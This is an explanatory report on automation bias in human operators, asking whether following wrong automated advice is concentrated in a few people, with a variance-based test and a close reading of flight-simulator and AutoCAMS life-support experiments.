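# Is automation bias concentrated in a minority of operators? Who follows wrong automated advice, and why

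## What automation bias is, and what a share of followers can show

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue or recommendation instead of seeking out and weighing information oneself. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described it under that name in 1996, when the aviation industry was giving computers more cockpit work because many accidents could be traced to human error. In *Automation*, her final report to NASA on a series of experiments, Skitka warned that aids meant to remove errors may also make new ones possible. The definition has changed little since. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) still start from the 1998 wording of Mosier and her colleagues, in which the automated cue serves as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

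The bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on an automated recommendation that is wrong. In a 1992 simulator study cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, one engine caught fire and an automated checklist advised the pilots to shut down the other one, which three quarters of them did. A quarter made the same mistake with a traditional checklist, so some of the people who make an error with an aid would have made it without one. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not report it. For example, a pilot on autopilot lets the aircraft drift off its altitude because no alert sounds, although the altimeter reading plainly differs from the altitude in the flight plan. In this report, a follower is a participant who acts on the wrong recommendation under study.

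Complacency is checking an automated function less often than its reliability and the task require. A control-room operator who should read a tank level every ten minutes but reads it once an hour is complacent, even if the tank never leaks. The standard depends on reliability because, as the engineering psychologist Neville Moray argued, it can be rational to check a very dependable system only rarely. Researchers used to treat complacency and automation bias as separate topics. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed studies of both and concluded that they overlap and that attention is central to each. They found that both occur in novices and experts.

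Verification is looking up the independent information needed to test a recommendation before acting on it. If an aid reports a leaking oxygen valve, the operator verifies the report by reading the oxygen flow and the tank level. Experimenters can record this step in a microworld, a simplified computer simulation of a complex job. One such microworld, AutoCAMS, puts participants in charge of a spacecraft's life-support system with the help of a diagnostic aid. Its readings stay hidden until the participant clicks on one, and then appear for ten seconds, so the log of mouse clicks shows what each person opened before accepting a diagnosis. (Whether the person took the reading in is another matter.)

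A first failure is the first wrong output a person meets after a run of correct ones, such as when an aid diagnoses twenty faults correctly and gets the twenty-first wrong. A person can have only one first failure with the same aid, which makes it hard to tell whether the same people follow wrong advice every time.

Research on AI advice uses other terms for much the same behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) uses "detrimental adherence" for a trial in which the participant follows incorrect AI advice.

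Following a wrong recommendation is not always automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues require that contradicting evidence was within the operator's practical reach, so a pilot with no instrument that could have exposed the error made a mistake but was not biased. A count of followers also combines what they call weak automation bias, where the person never consults the contradicting evidence, with strong automation bias, where the person attends to it but follows the machine anyway.

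### From "few followed" to "some people are prone"

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) inferred that individual differences "obviously make some individuals more prone to automation bias effects than others". In the second of their two AutoCAMS experiments, 9 of the 44 engineering students who had never seen the aid fail accepted its wrong diagnosis. Almost all of the students in this group, they wrote, had neglected checking to some extent.

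Widespread neglect of checks with only a minority following wrong advice doesn't show that the followers are a different kind of operator, because the same pattern can arise when all operators are alike. Suppose every operator skips one check in five, at random, and a single reading would expose the wrong diagnosis. Every operator then shows some neglect, but only about a fifth miss that reading and follow the diagnosis. They differ from the rest only in which reading they happened to skip that time.

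Three separate claims need different evidence. The prevalence claim is that few people follow a given wrong recommendation. The concentration claim is that the same few people do so repeatedly, and so account for most cases of following wrong advice. The prediction claim is that a test or a personnel file could identify those people beforehand.

Prevalence can be low without any concentration, as in a lottery where few people win each week and the winners change. It can also be high with complete concentration, if the same 60 of every 100 operators follow every wrong recommendation. Concentration does not guarantee prediction, since the same people might fail every time without any known test to identify them. If a few identifiable operators account for most of the cases where wrong advice is followed, it makes sense for an employer to select or train individuals. If the risk is spread evenly,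 screening people is wasted effort, and the employer has to change the aid or the work around it.

### Twenty followers in a hundred

Suppose that 100 operators each receive one wrong recommendation and 20 follow it. It may be that those 20 always follow wrong recommendations and the other 80 never do. It may also be that all 100 have a 0.2 probability of following any wrong recommendation, and these 20 happened to follow this one. Both explanations predict 20 followers, so this result alone cannot show which is correct.

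Suppose each operator now receives five wrong recommendations, independent of one another. If the same minority always follows, 80 people will follow none of the five. If everyone is equally likely to follow each one, the probability of following none is 0.8^5, or 0.328, so about 33 people will follow none and the other 67 will follow at least one.

Real people probably fall between these extremes, each with their own probability of following wrong advice. In a mixed group of 100 operators, for example, 40 might follow one wrong recommendation in twenty, 40 one in five, and 20 one in two. The average probability is again 0.2, so about 20 operators would follow any given wrong recommendation. After five wrong recommendations, about 45 would have followed none.

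| Expected result for 100 operators | Equal chances | Mixed group | Fixed minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the first wrong recommendation | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Follow none of five | 33 | 45 | 80 |
| Follow three or more of five | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| Variance of the number followed per person | 0.8 | 1.34 | 4.0 |

In the equal-chances column, about six people follow three or more wrong recommendations and 33 follow none, even though everyone is equally likely to follow wrong advice. An experimenter might mistake those six for unusually susceptible people. Luck always produces some spread between people, so evidence of real differences has to come from spread beyond that.

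The variance in the last row measures it. Take a person whose own probability of following is q. Over n wrong recommendations, the number this person follows varies by luck, with variance n·q(1 − q). People's expected totals also differ from one another, with variance n²·σ², where σ² is the variance of q across people. Averaging the first quantity over everybody and adding the second gives

Var(X) = n·p(1 − p) + n(n − 1)·σ²

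where X is the number of wrong recommendations a person follows and p is the average probability in the group. The first term is the spread that luck would produce if everyone shared the probability p. The second is the extra spread that comes from differences between people. In the example n is 5 and p is 0.2, so luck contributes 0.8. The mixed group has a σ² of 0.027, which adds 0.54, and the fixed minority has the largest σ² possible at that average, 0.16, which adds 3.2.

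With one wrong recommendation per person, n − 1 is zero, so the second term is zero whatever the value of σ². *A combined beta and normal random-effects model*, a statistical paper on repeated measurements, gives the general rule in technical form that the average of independent single yes/no outcomes determines their variance, whereas counts over several trials can vary more or less than their average implies. Even a sample of ten thousand operators, with one wrong recommendation each, would give a very precise estimate of prevalence but no information about concentration.

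### The formula applied to six wrong directives

One of the experiments in Skitka's report supplies the kind of data the formula needs. Students kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched four gauges and followed their position on a map, while an automated monitor announced events and told them which button to press. Skitka told them that the gauges and the map were always right but that the monitor could be wrong. Six times, the monitor's directive contradicted the instruments. Of the 39 students with the monitor, one never followed these wrong directives, two followed them once, seven twice, six three times, five four times, nine five times and nine all six times.

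The average is 3.92 out of six, a probability of about 0.65. If all 39 students had shared that probability, the variance of their totals would have been close to 1.4. It was about 3.0, and a difference that large is too big to be due to chance in a group of this size. Solving the formula for σ² gives roughly 0.054, so the students' individual probabilities had a standard deviation of about 0.23 around the average of 0.65. The six directives concerned three types of event, and any differences in how easy they were to see through cannot explain the excess variance, because unequal difficulty by itself would make the totals more alike.

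These students did differ, but the result does not look like a susceptible minority. All but one followed a directive at least once. The 18 students who followed five or six times made about 65 percent of the commission errors, but they were also 46 percent of the group. If anyone was unusual, it was the three students who followed once or never. All six directives also came in one session, so a student who decided that afternoon to follow every directive would add as much to the variance as one who defers to machines by temperament.

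### Evidence for each claim

Prevalence is the easiest to establish. It takes one wrong recommendation per person, a comparison group that does the same task without the aid, and enough participants. In the 2012 experiment, 9 of 44 students followed the wrong advice, or about 20 percent, but with so few people the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 11 to 35 percent. The figure also applies to only one task and one aid, and most of Skitka's students did follow wrong advice.

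To measure concentration, an experimenter has to give each person several wrong recommendations, but the first can change how people respond to the rest. Manzey and colleagues found that among 44 students who had already met a wrong diagnosis early in the session, only 2 followed the later one. The worked example assumed no such change. If people learn that much from a single failure, even very susceptible operators will look like people who err only once. An experimenter can reduce the problem by withholding feedback, so that participants do not find out they were misled, or by scattering the wrong recommendations among many correct ones and comparing people at the same point in the sequence.

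Experiments on AI advice often include enough wrong recommendations per person to show whether over-reliance is concentrated in a minority. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), participants solved 30 problems with an AI that was right 71 percent of the time in one version and 64 percent in another, so each person saw about nine to eleven wrong recommendations. But such studies usually report the average rate of over-reliance, which doesn't show how it is distributed across people. The variance in how many wrong recommendations each person followed would help show this, as would a table of how many people followed none, one, two and so on.

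Such a list also needs to show how each operator responded to correct advice. An operator who distrusts the aid and always ignores it never commits a commission error, but that doesn't show any skill in spotting bad advice, so that person shouldn't be counted as resistant to automation bias.

A retest shows whether the differences between people reflect a lasting trait. If the people who followed most in March also follow most in June, with new problems and preferably a different aid, they do. If the ranking changes substantially, the extra variance within each session came from something temporary, such as fatigue or a strategy for the day.

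Predicting who will follow wrong advice also requires a measure taken before anyone sees a wrong recommendation, and a test of that measure on people whose data were not used to choose it. Skitka's students who said that the monitor let them off-load responsibility also followed it more often, with a correlation of 0.66. That is a strong association by the standards of psychology, but the students answered the questionnaire after the trials, so their answers could just as easily describe what they had just done as what had led them to do it.

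Even a test that revealed every operator's exact probability of following wrong advice would be limited in how well it could predict who follows it at the next failure. In the mixed group above, the 20 most prone operators would supply 10 of the 20 expected followers, and the other 10 would come from the 80 operators who had passed the test. If all operators were equally likely to follow, no test could do better than chance. How well followers can be predicted therefore depends on how concentrated the following is, which a study that scores one wrong recommendation per person does not measure.

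## Pilots and students in flight simulators, 1996 to 2001

Skitka's experiments were half of a joint programme. She tested undergraduates in Chicago, while Mosier and her colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center tested professional pilots in similar situations in a flight simulator. The students followed most of the wrong directives they received, and nearly all the pilots followed a wrong directive during one staged emergency.

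### The engine fire that wasn't there

*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reported on pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens have replaced most of the dials. The flights gave them chances to make both omission and commission errors. According to the trade publication Aviation Today, the pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400, and on the way the crew alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. Before the flight, the researchers had reminded the pilots of five other indicators that would show a real fire.

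Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. Yet on a questionnaire after the flight, they said that an alert message alone is not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer. So they knew the rule and had heard it again that day.

The pilots' recollections were also unreliable. Mosier and colleagues found that when pilots described how they had reached their decisions, they were likely to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that had never appeared. This makes it hard to sort followers into types, because a pilot who sincerely recalls a nonexistent cue sounds like one who checked the warning and was misled by real evidence. Researchers can't tell the two apart by interviewing them, so they need a record, made during the task, of what people opened or looked at.

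### What the aid gave the students, and what it cost them

Unlike the false-fire test, Skitka's student experiment included a group that did the same task without the aid. Eighty students took part, half of them with the automated monitor, and each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. Across the flights, 100 events called for attention. The monitor handled 88 correctly, gave no alert for six and gave a wrong directive for the other six.

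| Average number handled correctly | With the monitor | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events the monitor got right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events it failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a wrong directive | 2.1 | about 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(She gives no separate figure for how the unaided students did on the six events in the third row. The 6.0 is what remains of their total after subtracting the other two rows.)

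Students with the monitor missed 41 percent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 percent. Only students with the monitor could make the error of following a wrong directive. The abstract of *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), which reported the experiment, states that people without the monitor outperformed those with it. That is true for the twelve events where the monitor failed. Over the whole session, though, students with the monitor handled about five more events correctly than students without it, because they handled eleven more correctly when the monitor was right and only six fewer when it failed.

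The aided students' total of 88.7 is almost exactly the monitor's own score of 88, and Skitka remarked on the match. The scores were this close even though the students did not always follow the monitor, because their errors and corrections nearly cancelled out. They got about five events wrong that the monitor had handled correctly, and they got between five and six right of the twelve on which it failed.

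On average, the students underestimated the monitor's reliability. They put it at about 82 percent, both for announcing events and for giving directives, when it was 94 percent for each. A student who believes that nearly one directive in five is wrong, and knows that the gauges are always right, has good reason to check the gauges, but most students still followed the wrong directives.

Students who gave higher estimates of how often the monitor issued bad directives did follow fewer of them, as one would expect, with a correlation of −0.44. Skitka describes this the other way round, as though students who thought the monitor most reliable had made the fewest errors, and calls the pattern contradictory. But the questionnaire asked about the monitor's failures, so a negative correlation means that the more sceptical students made fewer errors. These answers, too, came after the trials, so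 students who caught more of the six bad directives may have given higher estimates because they knew of more.

### Feeling accountable and being held accountable

The clearest difference between the pilots who erred and those who didn't was how accountable they felt. Mosier and colleagues (1998) found that pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they dealt with the automation were significantly more likely to double-check it against other cues and less likely to commit errors. Two years earlier, *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported the same association in two experiments, one with students and one with commercial pilots. The pilots are probably the same ones as in the 1998 paper, so the agreement between the two reports on pilots shouldn't count as a replication, but the students are a separate group. The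 association also fits the link between off-loading responsibility and commission errors among Skitka's students.

But the researchers had also tried to create accountability by varying the demands they placed on the pilots, and this had no significant effect. They found the association with felt accountability only in post hoc analyses. Perhaps conscientious pilots both feel responsible and check more, and the feeling doesn't cause the checking. Perhaps pilots who had just done well were more willing to call themselves accountable. Or the demands may have added little for people whose licences already depend on their decisions.

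A later result weakly favours the last of these. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka's group tested 181 people who were not pilots. Those held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. Outside pressure can therefore change how people use an aid, at least when they arrive with no professional responsibility for the outcome. This complicates the question of concentration, because if an instruction can move a person from one group to the other, some of the apparent difference between people comes from what they expect to have to justify afterwards.

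In one of the programme's studies, more experienced pilots made more omission errors. Pilots with thousands of hours in automated aircraft have spent that time with automation that worked, and may have learned to assume that nothing is wrong when they get no alert. But flight hours also correlate with age, rank and aircraft type, so experience alone may not explain the result.

### A second crew member, a reminder and a lesson

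Airliners have two pilots partly so that one can catch the other's mistakes. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether a second person also reduces automation bias. Of their 144 students, 48 worked alone and the other 96 formed 48 crews of two. The pilot in each crew steered and pressed the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for watching the instruments but also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. As before, the monitor missed six events and gave six wrong directives.

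Crews made as many errors as students working alone. Half of the participants saw the word "Verify" next to every directive, but this made no difference to the number of errors.

Skitka and her colleagues gave one group the usual instruction that they could check the monitor's directives against the instruments. They told a second group that they must check them. They gave a third group the same order and also taught them what omission and commission errors are, why people make them and how to prevent them. The third group followed significantly fewer wrong directives than either of the others. The order alone did not significantly reduce the number of wrong directives people followed. None of the instructions reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

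The spread within each training group matters as much here as the average. Each crew received six wrong directives, so the spread can be compared directly with what luck would produce, as in the previous section.

| Instruction | Average followed, of 6 | Variance if all had equal chances | Observed variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You can verify" | 3.84 | 1.38 | 2.59 |
| "You must verify" | 3.31 | 1.48 | 4.49 |
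| "You must verify", plus a lesson on the two errors | 2.59 | 1.47 | 2.96 |

The first row nearly repeats the original experiment, in which students followed 3.92 of the six on average. In every row the variance is well above what chance would produce, so some students or crews were more inclined to follow than others. The lesson lowered the average without removing these differences. This could mean that a group of followers resisted training, or that everyone improved a little from different starting points. The figures fit both explanations equally well, and nobody measured the same students before and after the lesson.

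The spread in the middle row is clearly the largest, and some students may have taken the bare instruction to verify seriously while others ignored it. With only 32 crews or solo students under each instruction, the difference in variance could still be chance. The possible split would be worth testing, because an instruction that works very well on some people and not at all on others can leave the average almost unchanged.

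Omission errors varied more than luck allows as well, with a variance of about 3.3 where equal chances would give 1.3. (Skitka also writes that 51 percent of participants made at least one omission error. That figure cannot be right if her mean and standard deviation are, since half the group would then have had to make nearly four errors each, and she reports that fewer than 30 percent made three or more.)

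It is less clear how much of this applies to professional crews. The parallel simulation at NASA Ames tested only two-person crews, so Skitka could conclude from it that automation bias persists in professional crews, but could not tell whether a second pilot reduces it. In 2001 Mosier's team reported that omission rates varied between individual pilots. This is some evidence that automation bias is concentrated in a minority of pilots, but only if the rates varied more than chance would produce.

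### Taking away the need to look

Skitka wrote three scenarios in which participants didn't have to look for any information, to find out whether people who followed wrong advice had never checked the instruments or had checked them and believed the computer anyway. In the first, 70 students imagined flying a damaged aircraft. The computer recommended shutting down engine 1, but the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. Each student made 18 choices, which varied in the stated reliability of the computer and of the gauges and in the distance to the nearest airport.

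On average the students favoured neither source and followed whichever was more reliable. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to check, not because they dismiss what they see. That is a reasonable inference, but the students had each source's reliability printed in front of them and nothing else to do, so their task was easier than the pilots'. Attention comes up again in the life-support experiments of 2012.

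The students' scores clustered around two values, which the average obscured. On a scale from −1, for always following the gauges, to +1, for always following the computer, the peaks were at −0.33 and +0.33. Skitka took this as a sign of important individual differences. The students may have differed in how they broke ties. The computer was more reliable in six of the 18 choices, the gauges were in six, and the two were equal in six. A student who always picks the more reliable source scores +0.33 (6/18) if they choose the computer in every tie, and −0.33 if they choose the gauges. If so, a preference for the computer affected choices mainly when the two sources were equally reliable, which is a much milder trait than a readiness to follow a computer against better information.

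She also tested whether these preferences were related to personality, giving the students a standard inventory of the five main personality traits and a scale that measures the wish for quick, definite answers. In the aircraft scenario, more closed-minded students tended to favour the computer. Students who disliked ambiguity tended to favour it in a scenario about a car, and those who preferred order did so in one about a nuclear power plant. Each correlation was about 0.26 and appeared in only one scenario. With around ten scales tested in three scenarios, one or two such correlations would turn up by chance.

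### How much was the event, and how much the person?

In the aircraft scenario, the computer and the gauges both indicated that an engine should be shut down, but not the same engine. In the car and nuclear scenarios, one indicated that action was needed and the other that nothing was wrong. The alarm came from the computer for half the students and from the gauges for the other half.

In the nuclear plant scenario, it made almost no difference whether the warning came from the computer or the gauges. About 68 percent of choices were to shut down the reactor when the computer recommended it, and about 69 percent when the gauges did. (These shares follow from Skitka's average scores of 0.36 and −0.38.) The preference for shutting down was stronger when an ignored fault could release radioactivity. In the car scenario, students tended to pull over on a warning from either source if the neighbourhood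 was safe, but this preference disappeared if it was dangerous.

A false engine-fire message has both of the features that pushed these students towards action. It calls for a response, and ignoring a real fire can be disastrous. Some of the near-unanimity among the pilots may therefore have had little to do with automation, since a fire bell wired directly to a faulty sensor might have had the same effect.

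A preference for acting can't be the whole explanation. In the 1992 simulation described earlier, the pilots had to decide which engine to shut down, so that preference favoured neither answer, yet far more of them chose the wrong engine with the automated checklist. In Skitka's flight task, too, some wrong directives gave the wrong button when participants had to press one anyway. For example, when all three gauges went into the red, the monitor's directive was to press something other than the reset button.

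The events can't explain why students who faced the same six directives differed so much. But they can explain much of the overall error rate, and when that rate is close to 100 percent, people can hardly differ. If 95 of every 100 pilots had shut down the engine, a perfect screening test could only have identified the five who wouldn't, too few to staff an airline's cockpits.

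## Wrong fault diagnoses in a simulated life-support system: the two studies of 2008

AutoCAMS records what people check, which the pilots' recollections could not supply. Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology ran a series of experiments with it, and two that they published in 2008 had very different results. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey reported that 74 percent of their participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues put the figure at 21 percent for the other experiment, by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey.

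### From the alarm to the repair

The life-support system has five subsystems. In the version that Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey used, they control oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, temperature and pressure. The subsystems normally run automatically, and the participant only has to watch them until a fault occurs, such as a leaking valve or a sensor that gives false values.

A master alarm then comes on, and the participant clicks an icon to acknowledge it. At the same time the aid, AFIRA, displays a diagnosis and steps for dealing with the fault. The participant can follow this advice at once or look for evidence first. Each click opens a tank level, a gas flow or a graph of the past four minutes for ten seconds. To fix the fault, the participant picks a repair order from a menu. The participant also controls the damaged subsystem by hand until it works again. The repair takes 60 seconds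 and succeeds only if the diagnosis was right.

Throughout the simulation, participants also have two side tasks. They must record the level of one parameter every 60 seconds, and click as fast as possible on a connection symbol that appears without warning about once a minute. These tasks give people a reason to skimp on checking, since a participant with nothing else to do could open every reading every time and lose nothing. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention.

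If a participant follows a wrong diagnosis in this task, the repair fails and they only have to keep controlling the subsystem by hand until they send the right repair order. A participant could therefore test a diagnosis by sending the repair order and seeing whether the fault is gone a minute later, which a pilot about to shut down an engine can't safely do.

### Scoring the checks

For each diagnosis, the researchers identified the readings an operator should check to test it. The verification score is the share of those readings that the participant opened after confirming the alarm and before sending the repair order. A participant who opens three of four relevant readings scores 0.75, and one who sends the repair order without opening any scores zero.

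The score doesn't depend on whether the diagnosis is right, so the researchers can calculate it for every fault. They can measure how thoroughly each person checks during a long run of correct diagnoses, then see whether those who checked least are more likely to follow a later wrong one. Skitka's questionnaires could not show this, because her students filled them in after the trials.

The score gives no credit for a reading opened seconds before the alarm, and it treats anything short of a full check as complacency, however dependable the aid has been. Bahner and colleagues took the idea of comparing operators with a normative model from Neville Moray. His view of dependable systems implies that a participant who opens half the readings for an aid that has never given a wrong diagnosis may be saving effort where it is safe. The best reason to call low scores complacent here is that the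 researchers had told all participants that the aid could fail and warned them to cross-check it.

### Training with failures

Both experiments tested whether people check more carefully after seeing the aid fail than after only being told that it can fail. They differed in the kind of failure people saw.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 participants. In training, one group saw some wrong diagnoses while the other received only the warning. The same three researchers had described what is probably the same experiment at a conference in 2006. According to Bahner and colleagues' summary of that report, participants who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than the others did. But they did not check the system any more often when there was no alarm, so they had become warier of the aid's diagnoses but not of the possibility that it would miss a fault. Across both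 groups, five of the 24 participants (21 percent) followed the wrong diagnosis in the test.

The experiment with Elepfandt reversed the training. Its participants were 24 engineering students, one of whom was excluded for ignoring the prescribed procedure. They spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults by hand. On another day they practised with the aid for an hour, during which ten faults occurred. The aid announced all ten to one group but only eight to the other, and after each practice unit the experimenter told this second group how well they had detected the faults. Every diagnosis the aid gave during practice was correct.

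The test lasted 100 minutes and was the same for everyone.

| Fault | What the aid did |
|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | Raised the alarm and gave the right diagnosis |
| 10 | Gave no alarm |
| 11 and 12 | Raised the alarm and gave the right diagnosis |
| 13 | Gave no alarm |
| 14 | Raised the alarm and gave a wrong diagnosis |

Students who had experienced missed alarms in training watched the system more closely. In the two minutes before a fault they opened about 19 readings a minute, against 14 for students who had only heard the warning. When the aid first stayed silent, at fault 10, 2 of the 11 students with that training (18 percent) failed to notice the problem before it became extreme, compared with 8 of the 10 who had only heard the warning (80 percent). The groups were small, and by fault 13 the difference had almost disappeared, at 2 of 11 (18 percent) and 2 of 9 (22 percent). The second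 group seems to have learned about as much from a single missed alarm during the test as the first group had from two in training.

None of this helped with diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60 percent of the relevant readings when the aid announced a fault, and they followed the aid's wrong diagnosis of fault 14 about equally often. The two experiments suggest that people become wary of the function they have seen fail but keep trusting the other. Bahner and colleagues therefore recommend that training include a failure of every function the aid performs.

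Training does not abolish automation bias, but it does make a difference. The abstract of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* states that training or instructions cannot prevent the bias, which is misleading if read as a claim that training has no effect. Wrong diagnoses in training made people check more, and Skitka's lesson on the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong directives that students followed. Students were also less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis if they had met one earlier in the session, in the AutoCAMS experiment with two groups of 44 that Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey described in *Misuse of automation* (2010).

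### Followers had checked less from the start

In the experiment with Elepfandt, 17 of the 23 students followed the wrong diagnosis at fault 14. By then all of them had worked through two faults that the aid had failed to announce, so few can have believed it was infallible.

The two groups had already behaved differently over the first nine faults, when every diagnosis was right. The students who later followed the wrong diagnosis had opened an average of 49 percent of the relevant readings, while the other six had opened 89 percent. This difference is large compared with the variation within each group. The test statistic that Bahner and colleagues report implies that whether a student later followed the wrong diagnosis accounts for about 42 percent of the variance in how thoroughly students had checked.

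The gap did not widen significantly between the first three faults and the last three. If followers had begun as careful checkers and relaxed as the aid kept giving correct diagnoses, their scores should have fallen during the session. Most of the difference seems to have been there from the start of the test, which suggests that it arose during training or earlier. The followers might have had a general habit of trusting advice. They might also have understood the system poorly, since a student who isn't sure which readings bear on a diagnosis will open fewer of them and be worse at spotting a contradiction.

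A modest difference in how often operators check readings can produce a large difference in how often they miss a wrong diagnosis. Suppose that an operator can detect a wrong diagnosis only by opening all the readings needed to test it, and that each operator opens each reading independently with a fixed probability. The chance of a complete check is then that probability raised to the power of the number of readings needed.

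| Chance of opening each reading | Complete check, 2 readings needed | 3 needed | 4 needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 24% | 12% | 6% |
| 0.89 | 79% | 70% | 63% |

When a check requires opening four readings, the careful operator completes it about eleven times as often as the other operator, despite being less than twice as likely to open any one reading. The calculation also shows how the difficulty of a fault could change the number of operators who follow wrong advice, even if the operators themselves stayed the same.

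Real operators probably develop routines, though, rather than opening readings at random. One person may always check the tank level and never the graph. That person would detect any wrong diagnosis that the tank level exposes and follow any that only the graph exposes. If routines differ in this way, two wrong diagnoses could mislead different people even though nobody's habits change. An experiment with only one wrong diagnosis can't show whether this happens.

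The researchers measured the verification score before the error and didn't pick it out afterwards from a long list of candidates, which strengthens it as a predictor of who will follow wrong advice. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had also found that followers tended to check less, although they had only five followers. But the first of the 2012 experiments found no such difference between followers and others in how many of the necessary readings they had opened.

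Nobody has shown how well the verification score would predict which students follow a wrong diagnosis, either. Predicting that all 23 students would follow it would have been right for 17 of them, or 74 percent, so a cut-off on the score would have to be right more often than that to be useful. The group averages of 49 and 89 percent don't show whether it would be, because that depends on how many followers scored as high as the students who caught the error, and the paper doesn't give individual scores.

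### Checking everything and following anyway

For fault 14 itself, Bahner and colleagues found that about 80 percent of followers had checked the diagnosis incompletely. The other 20 percent, which must be three or four students, had opened every reading they needed to prove it wrong but still sent the wrong repair order.

Low verification scores can't explain these students' mistake. They may have noticed the contradiction and decided to believe the aid, or they may have opened the readings out of habit without taking them in. The click log would look the same in both cases. Reichenbach and colleagues later tried to separate the two by questioning students immediately after the error. These students might also have misunderstood the readings, in which case they could have made the same mistake without any advice. The experiment had no group that worked without the aid, so we can't know how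 many of the 17 followers would have got fault 14 wrong on their own.

Bahner and colleagues attribute the errors of the 80 percent to complacency. That is probably right for most of them, but some might have followed the wrong diagnosis even after a full check, as the 20 percent did. An incomplete check doesn't show that the missing evidence would have changed the person's decision.

### Watching for silence and checking advice

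Followers and non-followers did not differ significantly in how many readings they opened when no alarm was on, or in how many of the two silent faults they overlooked. This suggests that accepting diagnoses without checking them and failing to watch the system during quiet periods do not come from a single trait of complacency. The effects of training fit this pattern, since each kind of failure in training changed only the behaviour it concerned.

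This is evidence against a general type of complacent operator who could be found by observing any one kind of checking. Errors might instead be concentrated in different people depending on the type of error, with one group making most commission errors and a largely different group making most omission errors. If so, an employer who selected staff for their habit of watching the gauges would gain no protection against wrong advice.

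Bahner and colleagues conclude that commission and omission errors "represent independent phenomena", but the evidence is weaker than it sounds because they compared 17 people with six. With groups that small, the averages would have to differ by about 1.4 standard deviations for the experiment to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. It could easily have missed a moderate link between the two kinds of complacency.

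The measure of monitoring was also cruder than the measure of checking. It counted clicks per minute, regardless of which readings were opened, so a student who kept returning to the same tank could look more vigilant than one who slowly checked all five subsystems. It also didn't distinguish the students who noticed the first silent fault from those who missed it, though it was designed to predict that error, so it isn't a strong test of whether monitoring is related to anything else.

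### Why 21 percent in one study and 74 in the other

Five of 24 people followed the wrong diagnosis in one experiment (95 percent confidence interval about 9 to 40 percent), and 17 of 23 did in the other (about 54 to 87 percent). A difference this large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand, so something about the people or the set-up must have differed.

Training is the most obvious explanation for the discrepancy between the two experiments. Some participants in the experiment with Hüper had already encountered wrong diagnoses in training, whereas nobody in the experiment with Elepfandt had. If the two training groups in the experiment with Hüper were equal in size, and all five followers were among the 12 people who had only heard the warning, the rate in that group would be 42 percent. With such small numbers, a gap between 5 of 12 and the 17 of 23 in the experiment with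 Elepfandt would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time, so training could in principle explain most of the discrepancy. If the five followers came from both groups, it explains much less.

The missed alarms at faults 10 and 13 are a less likely cause. Students might have learned from them to worry when the aid reported nothing and to feel safe once it reported a fault. If so, the students who had met two further missed alarms in training should have followed the wrong diagnosis more often than the rest, but they didn't.

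The wrong diagnosis may have been harder to detect. In the later version of AutoCAMS that Manzey and colleagues used, testing a diagnosis took two readings for the simplest faults and three or four for those of medium difficulty. For the most complex faults, the operator also had to intervene in the system and watch what happened. Operators completed 97.6 percent of the necessary steps for the simplest faults, 93.1 percent for those of medium difficulty and 91.1 percent for the most complex. The decline is small, but when each step is optional, the chance of a complete check can fall quickly as steps are added, as the two-, three- and four-reading columns in the table above show.

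Skill could also have mattered. Reichenbach and colleagues gave their students a 45-minute test on finding faults by hand and admitted only those who passed. About 20 percent of the admitted students who had not seen the aid fail later followed its wrong diagnosis. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey mention practice in manual diagnosis but no entrance test. If some of their students had not fully mastered the system, that would help explain why they opened so few readings and why so many followed the wrong diagnosis.

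The students who followed at a rate of 74 percent opened 60 percent of all the relevant readings in the experiment with Elepfandt. Students in the 2010 experiment opened more than 90 percent, but the later papers counted only the necessary readings, meaning the few that settle whether a diagnosis is right. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show that the first group were worse checkers. Manzey and colleagues later found that people who save effort drop the merely useful readings and keep opening most of the necessary ones, so students who opened 60 percent of the relevant readings could have opened a much higher share of the necessary ones.

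Published summaries of the series give different ranges for the share of followers. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Manzey and Raja Parasuraman, puts it at 20 to 50 percent. Reichenbach and colleagues gave 20 to 75 percent the same year, and Manzey and colleagues gave 21 to 75 percent in 2012. The review probably left out the experiment with Elepfandt, since no group in the other AutoCAMS experiments had a share above 50 percent. Its range therefore doesn't show that followers were the majority in at least one group.

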